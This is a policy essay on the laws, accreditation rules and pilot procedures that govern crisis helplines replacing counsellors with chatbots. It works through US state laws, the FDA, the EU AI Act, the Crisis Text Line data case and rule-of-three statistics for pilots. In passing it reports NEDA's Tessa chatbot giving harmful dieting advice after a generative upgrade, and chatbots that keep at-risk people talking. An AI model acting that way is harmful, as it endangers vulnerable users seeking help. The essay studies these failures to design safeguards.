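The Joint Commission accredits hospitals and treatment organisations, and its rules matter mainly to health systems. Its suicide-prevention goal, NPSG 15.01.01, requires a behavioural health organisation to screen its patients with a validated tool. Anyone who screens positive must then receive an evidence-based risk assessment. The organisation also needs written procedures for training staff and for monitoring patients at risk.

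Software could ask the screening questions, but a person has to be available for what follows. The PHQ-9 is one of the accepted screening tools, but Kaiser's shortened online version would not be suitable because it omits the suicide question. The Joint Commission (2026) reissued its behavioural health manual in January, so an organisation should check it for the goal's current number and wording.

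### What a service loses

No accreditor can fine a crisis line, but AAS can delay or suspend a certificate until the service fixes a problem. The service may appeal, though it pays for any second examination, and AAS makes the final decision. Accredited services file a yearly report on significant changes to the organisation or its services, so AAS would normally learn within about a year that a line had replaced its counsellors. Staff or callers could tell AAS sooner through its public complaints process, although it doesn't tell complainants the outcome.

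A 988 centre that loses accreditation could also lose its place in the network, along with the calls routed to it and the public money that pays for answering them. Joining the network takes about six to eight months, so a centre that changed its mind about chatbots would not get back in quickly.

An independent helpline has much less to lose by giving up accreditation. AAS advertises its certificate as an advantage with funders and insurers, so a line without it might face awkward questions from funders and perhaps a higher insurance premium. But it could keep its number, name and chatbot. Accreditation is therefore a strong check on centres in the 988 network but a weak one on charities like NEDA.

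### California's rules on triage

California's health plan law sets the clearest legal limits on automated triage. Section 1367.03 of the Health and Safety Code, as quoted in NUHW's 2026 complaint about Kaiser, requires a plan to offer telephone triage at all hours, with a wait of no more than 30 minutes. It defines triage as assessing a member's symptoms, through communication with a doctor, registered nurse or other qualified professional, to determine how urgently the member needs care.

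The section also limits what unlicensed staff may do. They may ask questions on behalf of a licensed colleague, but may not use the answers to assess the person or decide when the person needs to see a professional.

This rule applies to Kaiser, whose telephone line looks like a clear breach as the union describes it. The union quotes Kaiser materials that refer to "built-in logic and algorithm" that identifies a patient's level of distress before the clerk schedules care (Romeo). Kaiser could argue that clinicians designed the logic, so the clerk decides nothing. I doubt this would be enough, because the law defines triage as communication with a professional, not with a script a professional approved.

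The online questionnaire is a harder case because the detailed rules are about telephone triage, and a web page is not an "unlicensed staff person". Kaiser could say that the questionnaire is optional and that members who want triage can still phone. The union argues that the tool makes the same decision about the level of care, whatever Kaiser calls it. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Romeo that a licensed professional must make that decision.

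### California's rule on software in utilization review

Utilization review is a health plan's check on whether care is medically necessary. Section 1367.01(k) applies when a plan uses "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" for this purpose. The tool must not "supplant health care provider decision-making", or deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a licensed professional may judge.

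The rule covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, which would include a simple scoring rule, so Kaiser can't rely on its statement that its questionnaire doesn't use AI to make clinical decisions.

Kaiser has a better argument about what counts as a review. The section regulates how plans handle requests from providers, and the licensed reviewer must consider "the requesting provider's recommendation". A member who fills in a questionnaire has no requesting provider, so Kaiser could say there was nothing to review. The union argues that members can't get covered therapy without Kaiser's referral, so the questionnaire controls access to care. A regulator could reasonably decide this either way, and I think the complaint about the clerks is stronger.

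The missing suicide question may be easier for the state to act on. In its February 2025 findings, the Department of Managed Health Care wrote that professional standards require clinicians to screen everyone receiving mental health services for suicide risk during triage and intake, citing the Joint Commission's goal among other sources. A regulator that relies on this standard doesn't have to decide whether a questionnaire is AI, triage or utilization review. A state can also use a voluntary accreditor's standard to judge a health plan this way.

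None of these rules applies to a charity that runs a free helpline, because it isn't a health plan. They may not protect every Kaiser member either, because federal law limits what states can require of health benefits that employers fund themselves. The union's request to the regulators takes this into account.

### Two Californian bills

Two bills would have gone further. AB 2575 would protect health workers from retaliation when they override an AI recommendation, require facilities to tell workers more about the AI they use, and shift liability for harm to developers and facilities. AB 1979 would outlaw clinical decisions based solely on AI output and strengthen privacy protections.

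The protection for staff who override software addresses a weakness in systems where a clinician formally makes the decision but has reasons not to disagree with the software. It would help clinic staff, but not counsellors whose jobs have been eliminated.

Kaiser and the California Hospital Association opposed AB 2575. The association argued that the bill would undermine software that helps clinicians make decisions. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the bill would lock in the status quo and leave too little room for supervised experiments. NUHW and two nurses' unions supported both bills.

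Both bills were pending when Romeo's article appeared on 21 August 2026, and AB 2575 was awaiting a Senate floor vote. The legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August, and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills it passed. Each bill has therefore either become law or died, and a Californian organisation should check which before relying on it.

### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

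In 2025 three states passed laws aimed at AI in mental health care. Other states have been considering similar laws, and legislatures often amend new ones, so a board should check the current law in every state where people will use its chatbot.

Illinois has the strictest law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

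The Act defines therapy broadly, including services meant to improve a person's mental health. Read literally, the definition might cover a crisis-line volunteer as well as a chatbot. But the Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Peer support in the Act comes from people with lived experience, so a chatbot could hardly qualify. A charity would more likely argue that its chatbot was self-help material.

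Nevada's AB 406 bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can deliver professional mental health care, and from offering systems programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $15,000. Crisis lines rely on trained volunteers with no licence, so a charity could argue that answering a crisis line isn't professional care and that the law therefore doesn't cover a chatbot doing the same work.

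Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. The supplier must tell users that they are talking to AI, may not sell their health information, and faces limits on advertising within the conversation. The law covers generative chatbots that a reasonable person would think can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, but not tools that give only scripted output. Its duties apply to "suppliers", a term from consumer law, and it is unclear whether they include a charity that gives a chatbot away. A company that sold the software to the charity would have more trouble arguing that it was exempt.

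Under the Illinois and Nevada laws, a charity is more likely to be exempt the more clearly it states that its chatbot isn't therapy. This is a weakness because a disclaimer doesn't change who uses the chatbot or what they tell it.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York have also regulated companion chatbots, which maintain something like a personal relationship with a user. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and reminders that the companion isn't human.

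These laws could cover a charity's chatbot if it held a series of personal conversations with the same user, but they probably don't cover one that only handles one-off contacts. Their main safeguard is a referral to a crisis line, so they do little for someone who has contacted one and reached a chatbot.

California's AB 489, also in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care. It would stop a helpline's chatbot from posing as a nurse or psychologist, but would not stop the helpline from using a chatbot.

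### The FDA and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. This applies even if a charity gives the software away. Wellness products that make no claim about a disease generally fall outside the rules, and the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against some low-risk products.

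In November 2025 the FDA's advisory committee on digital health met to discuss generative AI for mental health. At that point the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition.

Whether a crisis line's chatbot needs FDA oversight depends largely on what the supplier claims it does. A chatbot that "treats depression" needs oversight, but one that "supports wellbeing" probably doesn't. The position is less clear for software that claims to assess a caller's risk of suicide. The board should ask the supplier for its regulatory position in writing. If the supplier says the product isn't a medical device, the FDA hasn't checked whether it works.

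### The European Union and the UK

European law covers charities more readily, because the EU's AI Act applies to systems supplied free of charge as well as those sold. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. A European helpline therefore can't let callers believe that a chatbot is a volunteer.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, which bring duties such as human oversight, record-keeping and risk management. These uses include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending emergency services, or triage patients in emergency health care. A chatbot that decided whether to send an ambulance would probably count as high-risk. A tool that orders the queue on a listening line might not, because it is unclear whether a call to such a line is an "emergency call". These duties were due to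 apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027. A service should check which date now applies.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK applies to organisations of any size or tax status. A conversation about suicide contains health data, which a service may process only on specific legal grounds. The law also protects people against significant decisions made solely by automated means. Letting a chatbot choose by itself who can speak to a counsellor might well count as such a decision, although no court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

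The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental health products in 2025. Like the FDA, the MHRA looks mainly at what a product is intended for and what it does.

### Which rules reach a free helpline

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a free charity helpline? |
|---|---|---|
| AAS, ICH, UK Helplines Standard | Services that apply | Only by choice |
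| 988 network rules | Member centres | Only members |
| California 1367.03 and 1367.01(k) | Health plans | No |
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy | Perhaps; self-help material is exempt |
| Nevada | AI providers | Perhaps, if the chatbot does a professional's work |
| Utah | Suppliers of generative mental health chatbots | Uncertain; scripted chatbots are exempt |
| California SB 243 and New York | Operators of companion chatbots | Only if the chatbot keeps up a relationship |
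| FDA | Makers of devices for a disease | Only if the chatbot's purpose is medical |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems, paid or free | Yes, at least for disclosure |
| EU and UK data protection | Anyone handling personal data in their work | Yes |

The gap in American regulation exists because states license professions and regulate insurers, and crisis lines developed as neither. Volunteers staffed them, and nobody wanted to require volunteers to have a clinical degree. That freedom let charities answer far more calls than licensed clinicians could have, but it also means a charity breaches no licence when it replaces its volunteers with chatbots. The remaining checks are general ones, such as negligence lawsuits, the charity's contracts with funders, and a state attorney general's power to oversee charities. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices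 but generally has no authority over genuine non-profits, though it can act against the company that supplies the chatbot.

### Whether these rules would have stopped NEDA

Most of the AI rules were issued after NEDA closed its helpline in June 2023. AAS released the 14th edition of its accreditation standards that December, and the Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws followed in 2025. Even if they had all been in force, they would have done little to keep the helpline open, because none of them requires a charity to keep running a service. The 988 network's rule that trained people must answer would not have applied either, because NEDA's helpline was not a 988 centre.

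The rules might have had more effect on the chatbot. Tessa's designers built it as a scripted course on body image, which Utah's law exempts and Illinois would probably treat as self-help material. The generative feature Cass added in 2022 could have brought it under Utah's law, but a notice that users were talking to AI would not have prevented the dieting advice. California's rules on health plans would have been irrelevant.

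The FDA might have had a stronger claim. NEDA offered Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and software meant to prevent a disease can be a medical device. The agency doesn't appear to have acted on Tessa and may well have regarded a body-image course as low-risk.

The AAS clause on drift comes closest to addressing what went wrong. It would have required NEDA to assign someone to check whether the software still worked as intended, and that person would have had reason to ask Cass what its upgrade had changed. But the clause would have applied only if NEDA had sought accreditation, and AAS would then have expected it to have a staffed crisis line.

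## Deciding, piloting and stopping

No trial has settled whether a crisis line should use a chatbot, and a free charity helpline may have no regulator to stop it from using one. A board considering a chatbot therefore has to gather its own evidence, in an order that still lets it abandon the plan.

| Step | Who does it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the reason and other uses of the same money | Chief executive drafts, board approves | Managers fit the reason to a product they have already chosen | The paper names a supplier but prices no alternative |
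| 2. Measure the human service | Service manager; an outsider checks a sample | Measurement starts after the announcement | The figures cover only months when staff were leaving |
| 3. Review safety | A clinician and a software tester with no tie to the supplier or the budget | Reviewers see documents or a demonstration, not the working system | Their report repeats the supplier's figures |
| 4. Consult staff and users | Staff representatives, volunteers, people who have used the line | Consultation follows the contract | Nothing in the proposal changes |
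| 5. Set stopping limits | Reviewers propose, board adopts | The limits are vague, such as "serious concerns" | Managers argue about whether an event counts |
| 6. Pilot beside the human service | Service manager | Vacancies stay open during the pilot | The rota has fewer counsellor hours than before |
| 7. Publish the results | Board | Only good results come out | The plan has no publication date |
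| 8. Keep the means to restore the service | Board and service manager | Trained people drift away | The line can't run a shift without the chatbot |

The invented crisis line from the cost calculation can serve as an example. It receives eight contacts an hour and keeps five counsellors on duty day and night. About 14% of the people who contact it, or 27 a day, hang up before anyone answers. Its managers want to use a chatbot for simple contacts and later cut one counsellor from each shift.

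### The reason, the alternatives and the baseline

The problem here is that 27 people a day hang up. The chief executive should need only a page to state that problem, the figure that will show whether it has improved, and what else the money could buy.

*A Responsible AI Readiness Framework for Digital Self-Management Platforms* (Kang, Lee and Gim, 2026) offers a useful test from work on software for people with acid reflux. Its "necessity gate" lets a service add AI only for a clinically meaningful benefit, stated beforehand, that a fixed rule-based version can't provide. If most of a crisis line's simple contacts want the number of a local clinic, a better web page might be enough.

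Boards should compare the pilot and its alternatives in the same units. The pilot described below would take about 500 hours of staff time over four months. That would be enough to put a sixth counsellor on duty for four hours every evening over the same period, and many boards should try that first.

The service manager then collects the baseline measures described earlier, before anyone announces a decision. Someone outside the team should rescore a sample, because a poor baseline would help a manager who wants the chatbot.

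### Reviewing safety with READI

The reviewers need a framework, and the best known for this purpose is READI (Readiness Evaluation for AI-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation). *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) explains its six criteria. The questions in the last column adapt them to a crisis line.

| Criterion | What the application should do | Question for a crisis line |
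|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prevent dangerous behaviour and show no extreme traits itself | How many people in danger did it miss, and how many of the rest reached a person? |
| Privacy | Keep information confidential and let people see their own | Who holds the transcripts, and may the supplier train on them? |
| Equity | Work equally well for every group | Has anyone tested it in each language that callers use? |
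| Engagement | Hold people's attention neither too little nor too much | Does it keep people talking who need a counsellor? |
| Effectiveness | Reduce symptoms and improve quality of life | Do people end the conversation as much calmer as they do with a counsellor? |
| Implementation | Fit existing work and justify its cost | Who answers when it passes someone on, and at what hours? |

An application can do well on some criteria and badly on others. Stade and colleagues give the example of a depression chatbot that detects suicidal users and protects their data, but has not been shown to work better than no treatment. Very high daily use might also count against it, as a sign that it is too engaging. They recommend repeating the evaluation after launch, because both the technology and the setting change.

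Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, point out that READI produces no score and that nobody has reported a validation study of it. They also found no report that people with personal experience of mental health problems had helped to design its criteria. They acknowledge that their own competing framework has the last two weaknesses as well.

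The six criteria also leave a gap for a board considering substitution, because they cover the application but not the service it would replace. Stade and colleagues do want developers to compare a chatbot with standard treatment, which on a crisis line means counsellors. But a chatbot could meet all six criteria while the people who took the hardest calls lose their jobs.

The supplier's published research is unlikely to answer most of these questions. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers applied READI to 114 studies of client-facing tools, the average study met 1.3 of 12 detailed criteria and a third met none. According to the abstract of *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, only 36 studies had human participants using a tool. Half of those had 42 participants or fewer, and 35 recruited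 people without a diagnosed disorder. Crawford and colleagues are using READI to sort the studies in their review of AI on crisis lines, which should show whether research on AI crisis lines is any better.

The reviewers also have to use the chatbot themselves, at night and at weekends, and follow a test case all the way to a human. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found that few systems had a predefined route to human responders. Some problems appear only in use. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) describes a checklist for new AI tools that an English hospital drew up from gaps it had found in its own projects, mainly software that reads X-rays and prostate scans. The hospital has tested the checklist only on those projects, so a crisis line would have to add its own items.

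### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line's dealings with the company Loris show why independence is hard to secure. danah boyd, a technology researcher who sat on the charity's board from the start, described the dealings in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022).

Volunteers kept telling the board that their crisis training helped them at work. Companies could pay for such training, and the charity needed income that did not depend on donors. The board feared that selling it would distract the charity, so it let the founder start a separate for-profit company, Loris. The charity kept a significant share and the right to a seat on Loris's board, and gave the company controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed. Some directors saw the share as protection against financial trouble. boyd voted in favour, hoping that teaching more people these skills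 would reduce the need for a crisis line, but wrote in 2022 that this vote had been a mistake.

The charity made the decision under ordinary pressures. Foundations wanted it to find other sources of money, insurers wanted its data, and technology companies sent it people in crisis without paying for their care.

In June 2020 staff raised serious concerns about the organisation, including its data practices. The board commissioned three audits and froze the agreement with Loris, but postponed deciding whether to end it until a new chief executive was in place. Loris meanwhile advertised that its software drew on analysis of nearly 200 million messages, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The charity ended the arrangement on 31 January 2022, three days after Politico reported on it, and asked Loris to delete the data.

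Crisis Text Line says that Loris had no access to its data after early 2020 and that the charity never gained financially. Its chief executive repeated this in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025) and disclosed having worked for an investor in Loris. If the charity's account is right, it faced a great deal of public anger over an arrangement that earned it no money.

Crisis Text Line defended its data sharing by quoting the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had once called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied that it had based those words on a discussion of the charity's policies for academic research and had never reviewed its systems, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). EPIC (2022) added that commercial use of crisis-line messages crosses an ethical line, however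 thoroughly they are anonymised. A board should therefore ask every outside reviewer what they examined, and should not count praise from someone who examined only policies as a review.

boyd had insisted that Crisis Text Line should never automate its conversations. The same ownership structure would be worse with a chatbot supplier, because a charity that owned part of the supplier would profit from replacing its own staff. The invented line therefore adopts three rules. Neither the charity nor its managers and trustees may own a stake in the supplier. The supplier may use transcripts only to run the service. The line holds its own copy of the data, as a Berlin hospital's researchers did in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot whose maker had no access to the research data.

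### Consulting staff and users

Before choosing a supplier, the service manager should ask counsellors which seemingly simple contacts turn out not to be, and ask people who have used the line what would make them hang up. At that stage the manager can still change the tasks, the hours or the whole plan. If staff have a union, the manager should also agree with it then on the contract wording that Kaiser's therapists have been fighting over.

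NEDA's staff learned of the helpline's closure and the chatbot in a single announcement. Managers can also fail to consult staff in a less obvious way, by holding many meetings and changing nothing. The board should therefore ask for a list of staff objections with the managers' answer to each, and talk to a few counsellors without their managers in the room.

People who have been suicidal should help write the chatbot's opening message. UMass Chan Medical School's *guidance for researchers and developers of suicide prevention technology tools* recommends giving chatbots names such as "JoeBot" instead of human names, and using human profile pictures only for humans.

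### How many conversations the pilot needs

If half of the line's 48 simple contacts a day choose the chatbot, it will have 24 conversations a day. The board wants to know how often the chatbot gives a harmful reply, meaning one that could leave somebody less safe. Even if there are none in the pilot, the true rate could be above zero.

If n conversations pass without harm, the board can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 3 ÷ n. This "rule of three" works for any n above about 30. If each conversation has a probability p of harm, the chance that all n pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because some were reporting operations with no complications.

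A similar calculation covers a pilot with one harmful reply, where the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.74.

| Harm rate to rule out | Conversations needed with no harmful reply | Days at 24 a day | Conversations needed with one harmful reply | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 13 | 474 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 | 4,744 | 198 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,250 | 47,440 | 1,977 |

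The line chooses a pilot of 3,000 conversations, which takes about four months. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take more than three years, so no small service can do this with a pilot.

The rule of three applies only to conversations that somebody has read. Before the last weekend of its chatbot, Tessa, NEDA believed that 5,200 people had used it without complaint. The rule would put the harm rate below 1 in 1,700, but only if everyone who got bad advice had recognised it and complained. That weekend, Tessa's supplier judged about one message in a thousand harmful. At 20 messages a conversation, that is roughly one conversation in 50, so reading 150 conversations would have given a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. Visitors that weekend asked unusually pointed questions, so testers need to ask pointed questions too.

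Readers also miss things. If they spot only four harmful replies in five, the line needs 3,750 conversations instead of 3,000.

The pilot provides much less evidence about people in danger. If 2% of the chatbot's users are at high risk, 3,000 conversations include only 60 of them, and even a chatbot that missed none of the 60 could still miss one in 20 in wider use. Before the pilot, the reviewers should run the risk detector on about 300 high-risk transcripts from the line's own records, if its privacy terms allow that. This would expose a poor detector before any caller used the chatbot, though it wouldn't show how the chatbot would have replied.

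The chatbot would require about 500 hours of staff time. Reading every conversation at five minutes each takes 250 hours, and a clinician's half-day a week adds about 70. If the chatbot passes on one conversation in ten, 300 people will need a counsellor for about 36 minutes each, or 180 hours. The line in this example pays a larger neighbouring line to take them, because keeping a counsellor of its own available day and night would take 3,000 hours. Glasner and colleagues found that 13% of general users and 20.5% of users with symptoms screened positive for suicide risk, so the neighbouring line should be ready to take twice as many people.

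The chatbot would free at most 600 hours of counselling over the same period (3,000 conversations at 12 minutes each), so the board should expect the pilot to save almost nothing.

### Setting the limits

The board has to set its limits before the first conversation, when nobody has a result to defend. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* recommends the same for drug trials, including those with no comparison group.

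Some events should suspend the chatbot at once. A *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* protocol (2026), for a trial with elite athletes, lists a suicide attempt or death by any participant and two or more alerts at the highest level. An ethics board must approve any restart. A crisis line can't copy the first item directly, because some of its users will attempt suicide whoever answers them. The invented line suspends the chatbot for its own conduct instead:

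- a reply that encourages self-harm or gives dangerous advice
- a person in danger who asks for a human and gets no way to reach one
- a change to the software that the supplier did not announce

It also reviews any known death or attempt by a recent user within two days, without assuming that the chatbot caused it.

Suspension should not count as failure, because even a chatbot with a true harm rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the line's standard allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a harmful reply. If fixing the problem changes the software, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier conversations were with a different product. Golden and Aboujaoude use the same argument to support tying every evaluation to a documented version.

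Failed handovers are more frequent, so the line needs to count them. It calls a handover failed if the person has not reached a human within five minutes, and it will accept a failure rate of up to 4%. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, a trial of a vein procedure for multiple sclerosis, used the same 4% limit for serious adverse events, so the line can reuse its table. The method behind the table starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and updates with each case. A review is due once there is at least a 90% probability that the true rate is above 4%.

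| Handovers so far | Reached by about day | Failures that trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 27 | 11 | 2 |
| 28 to 44 | 18 | 3 |
| 62 to 79 | 33 | 5 |
| 118 to 137 | 57 | 8 |
| 282 to 302 | 126 | 16 |

Holding a review after two failures is reasonable. If the chatbot's handovers fail 1% of the time, the chance of a review within the first 27 handovers is only 3%. If they fail 10% of the time, the chance is 77%. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* recommends choosing an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, then simulating the trial to see how often a limit would stop it.

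Stopping limits designed for large trials can be far too loose for a crisis line. *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way* describes a study of rehabilitation after brain injury whose safety committee could recommend stopping if serious events exceeded those under usual care by three standard errors. With two equal groups, that means about nine events against none under usual care, and a crisis line should not wait for that many before stopping a pilot.

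### Running the pilot

The shift supervisor must be able to switch the chatbot off without asking anyone, and only the independent reviewers may approve switching it on again. Staff should report adverse events quickly. *An intervention study on the secondary prevention medication adherence* tests a digital programme for stroke patients and requires staff to report adverse events within 24 hours. At least two outside experts monitor the data and may recommend suspending the trial.

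Readers should go through the transcripts daily and record what they find. A second person should then read a sample without seeing the first readers' verdicts. The Berlin researchers read their transcripts twice a week but did not measure how often the software missed a risk or raised a false alarm, so their study can't support a claim about either rate.

Every counselling post stays filled throughout, so that the board can measure the handling time of the contacts that remain.

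That figure is enough to judge the managers' plan for the invented line. If the chatbot takes 24 simple contacts a day, the remaining ones average about 33 minutes. With five counsellors, the mean wait falls from 16.6 minutes to 13, if nobody hangs up. With four, it rises to nearly two and a half hours, because the chatbot has freed only a fifth of one counsellor's seat. Even a flawless pilot would justify keeping the chatbot as an addition but not cutting the post.

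### Publishing and keeping a way back

The board should announce a date for publishing the pilot's results before the pilot begins, and keep to it even if the chatbot fails. A short report would give the software version, the number of conversations, every suspension and its cause, the failed handovers, and the number of people who declined the chatbot. It should leave out transcripts and any detail that could identify a caller. If the only account comes from the supplier, as with Limbic's case study of Rogers, other services learn only about the successes.

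To restore a service, a line needs people, phone numbers, accreditation and a contract it can leave at short notice. If the invented line ever removed a seat, it would lose more than four full-time posts, and replacing them would take about 440 hours of initial training. It should keep the money for those posts in reserve for at least a year.

The simplest check is a quarterly drill in which the supervisor turns the chatbot off for a full day and counts how many people hang up. If the number jumps, the line has come to depend on the chatbot, regardless of its staffing plan.

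### Conditions from funders, duties of trustees

A board under financial pressure may skip steps, so the people who pay for the service should attach conditions of their own.

| Condition | How a service could get round it | What the funder checks |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor hours stay at the baseline during the pilot and for a year after | Leave posts vacant, or count supervisors as counsellors | Rotas and payroll, not the list of posts |
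| Anyone can ask for a person and reach one within five minutes, at any hour | Put them at the back of the ordinary queue | Test contacts at 4 a.m. and on Sundays |
| Savings go into counselling or training | Report the saving as overheads | Hours of counselling bought with it |
| Staff report serious incidents to the funder and the reviewers within 24 hours | Define "serious" narrowly | A random sample of transcripts against the incident log |

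Funders need to pay for what they require. If a grant requires a night-time counsellor but covers only software, the charity must break the condition or cut something else. Funders that hold shares in the supplier should not help judge the pilot. Golden and Aboujaoude would bar companies that fund evaluations from judging their own or competing products, and would protect evaluators from losing money over an unfavourable finding. Both rules would work for a single grant.

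Trustees have the final responsibility. In the United States, directors of a non-profit have a duty of care (to make informed decisions), a duty of loyalty (to put the organisation's interests before their own) and a duty to follow its stated purpose. British trustees have broadly similar duties. None of these obliges a board to choose the cheapest service. When a board is considering a chatbot, care means reading some transcripts as well as the summary, and loyalty means that any trustee with an interest in the supplier declares it and leaves the room for the vote.

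Enforcement is weak, since regulators rarely overrule a board that decided honestly and on good information. The minutes should therefore record the reason for the decision, the alternatives, any dissent and the evidence each trustee saw, so that funders and staff can hold the board accountable.

### The objection that caution leaves people unanswered

Critics can argue that such rules protect a service that is already failing. At today's rate, nearly 3,400 people will hang up during the invented line's 125-day pilot. Those hang-ups would not prompt a review of the human service, although two early failed handovers are enough to trigger a review of the chatbot. A staffing condition could also preserve a rota that suits the staff better than the callers.

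The double standard is real, and the remedy is to set a limit for the human service too. The board of the invented line could decide that if more than 10% of people hang up in each of three consecutive months, it must choose within a month between hiring, sharing a queue with another line and adding an overflow chatbot. Funders can reduce the risk of protecting a bad rota by counting counsellor hours at the times people call, and by letting the condition lapse after a year unless they renew it.

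The rest of the objection is based on a misunderstanding of what the rules delay. The procedure allows a chatbot to answer alongside the five counsellors as soon as the reviewers are satisfied, and from its first day this reduces the number of people who hang up. The procedure delays only the removal of the fifth counsellor, which on this line would leave more people unanswered.

Some services have no money to hire staff and no neighbouring line to share calls with. They can justify a shorter procedure if the chatbot answers only people who have already waited ten minutes. The board could accept a smaller pilot and a higher rate of clumsy replies, because these people would otherwise get no reply. It should still keep the independent review, the list of events that suspend the chatbot and a working way to reach a person, because people in immediate danger will contact the chatbot on its first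 busy night.
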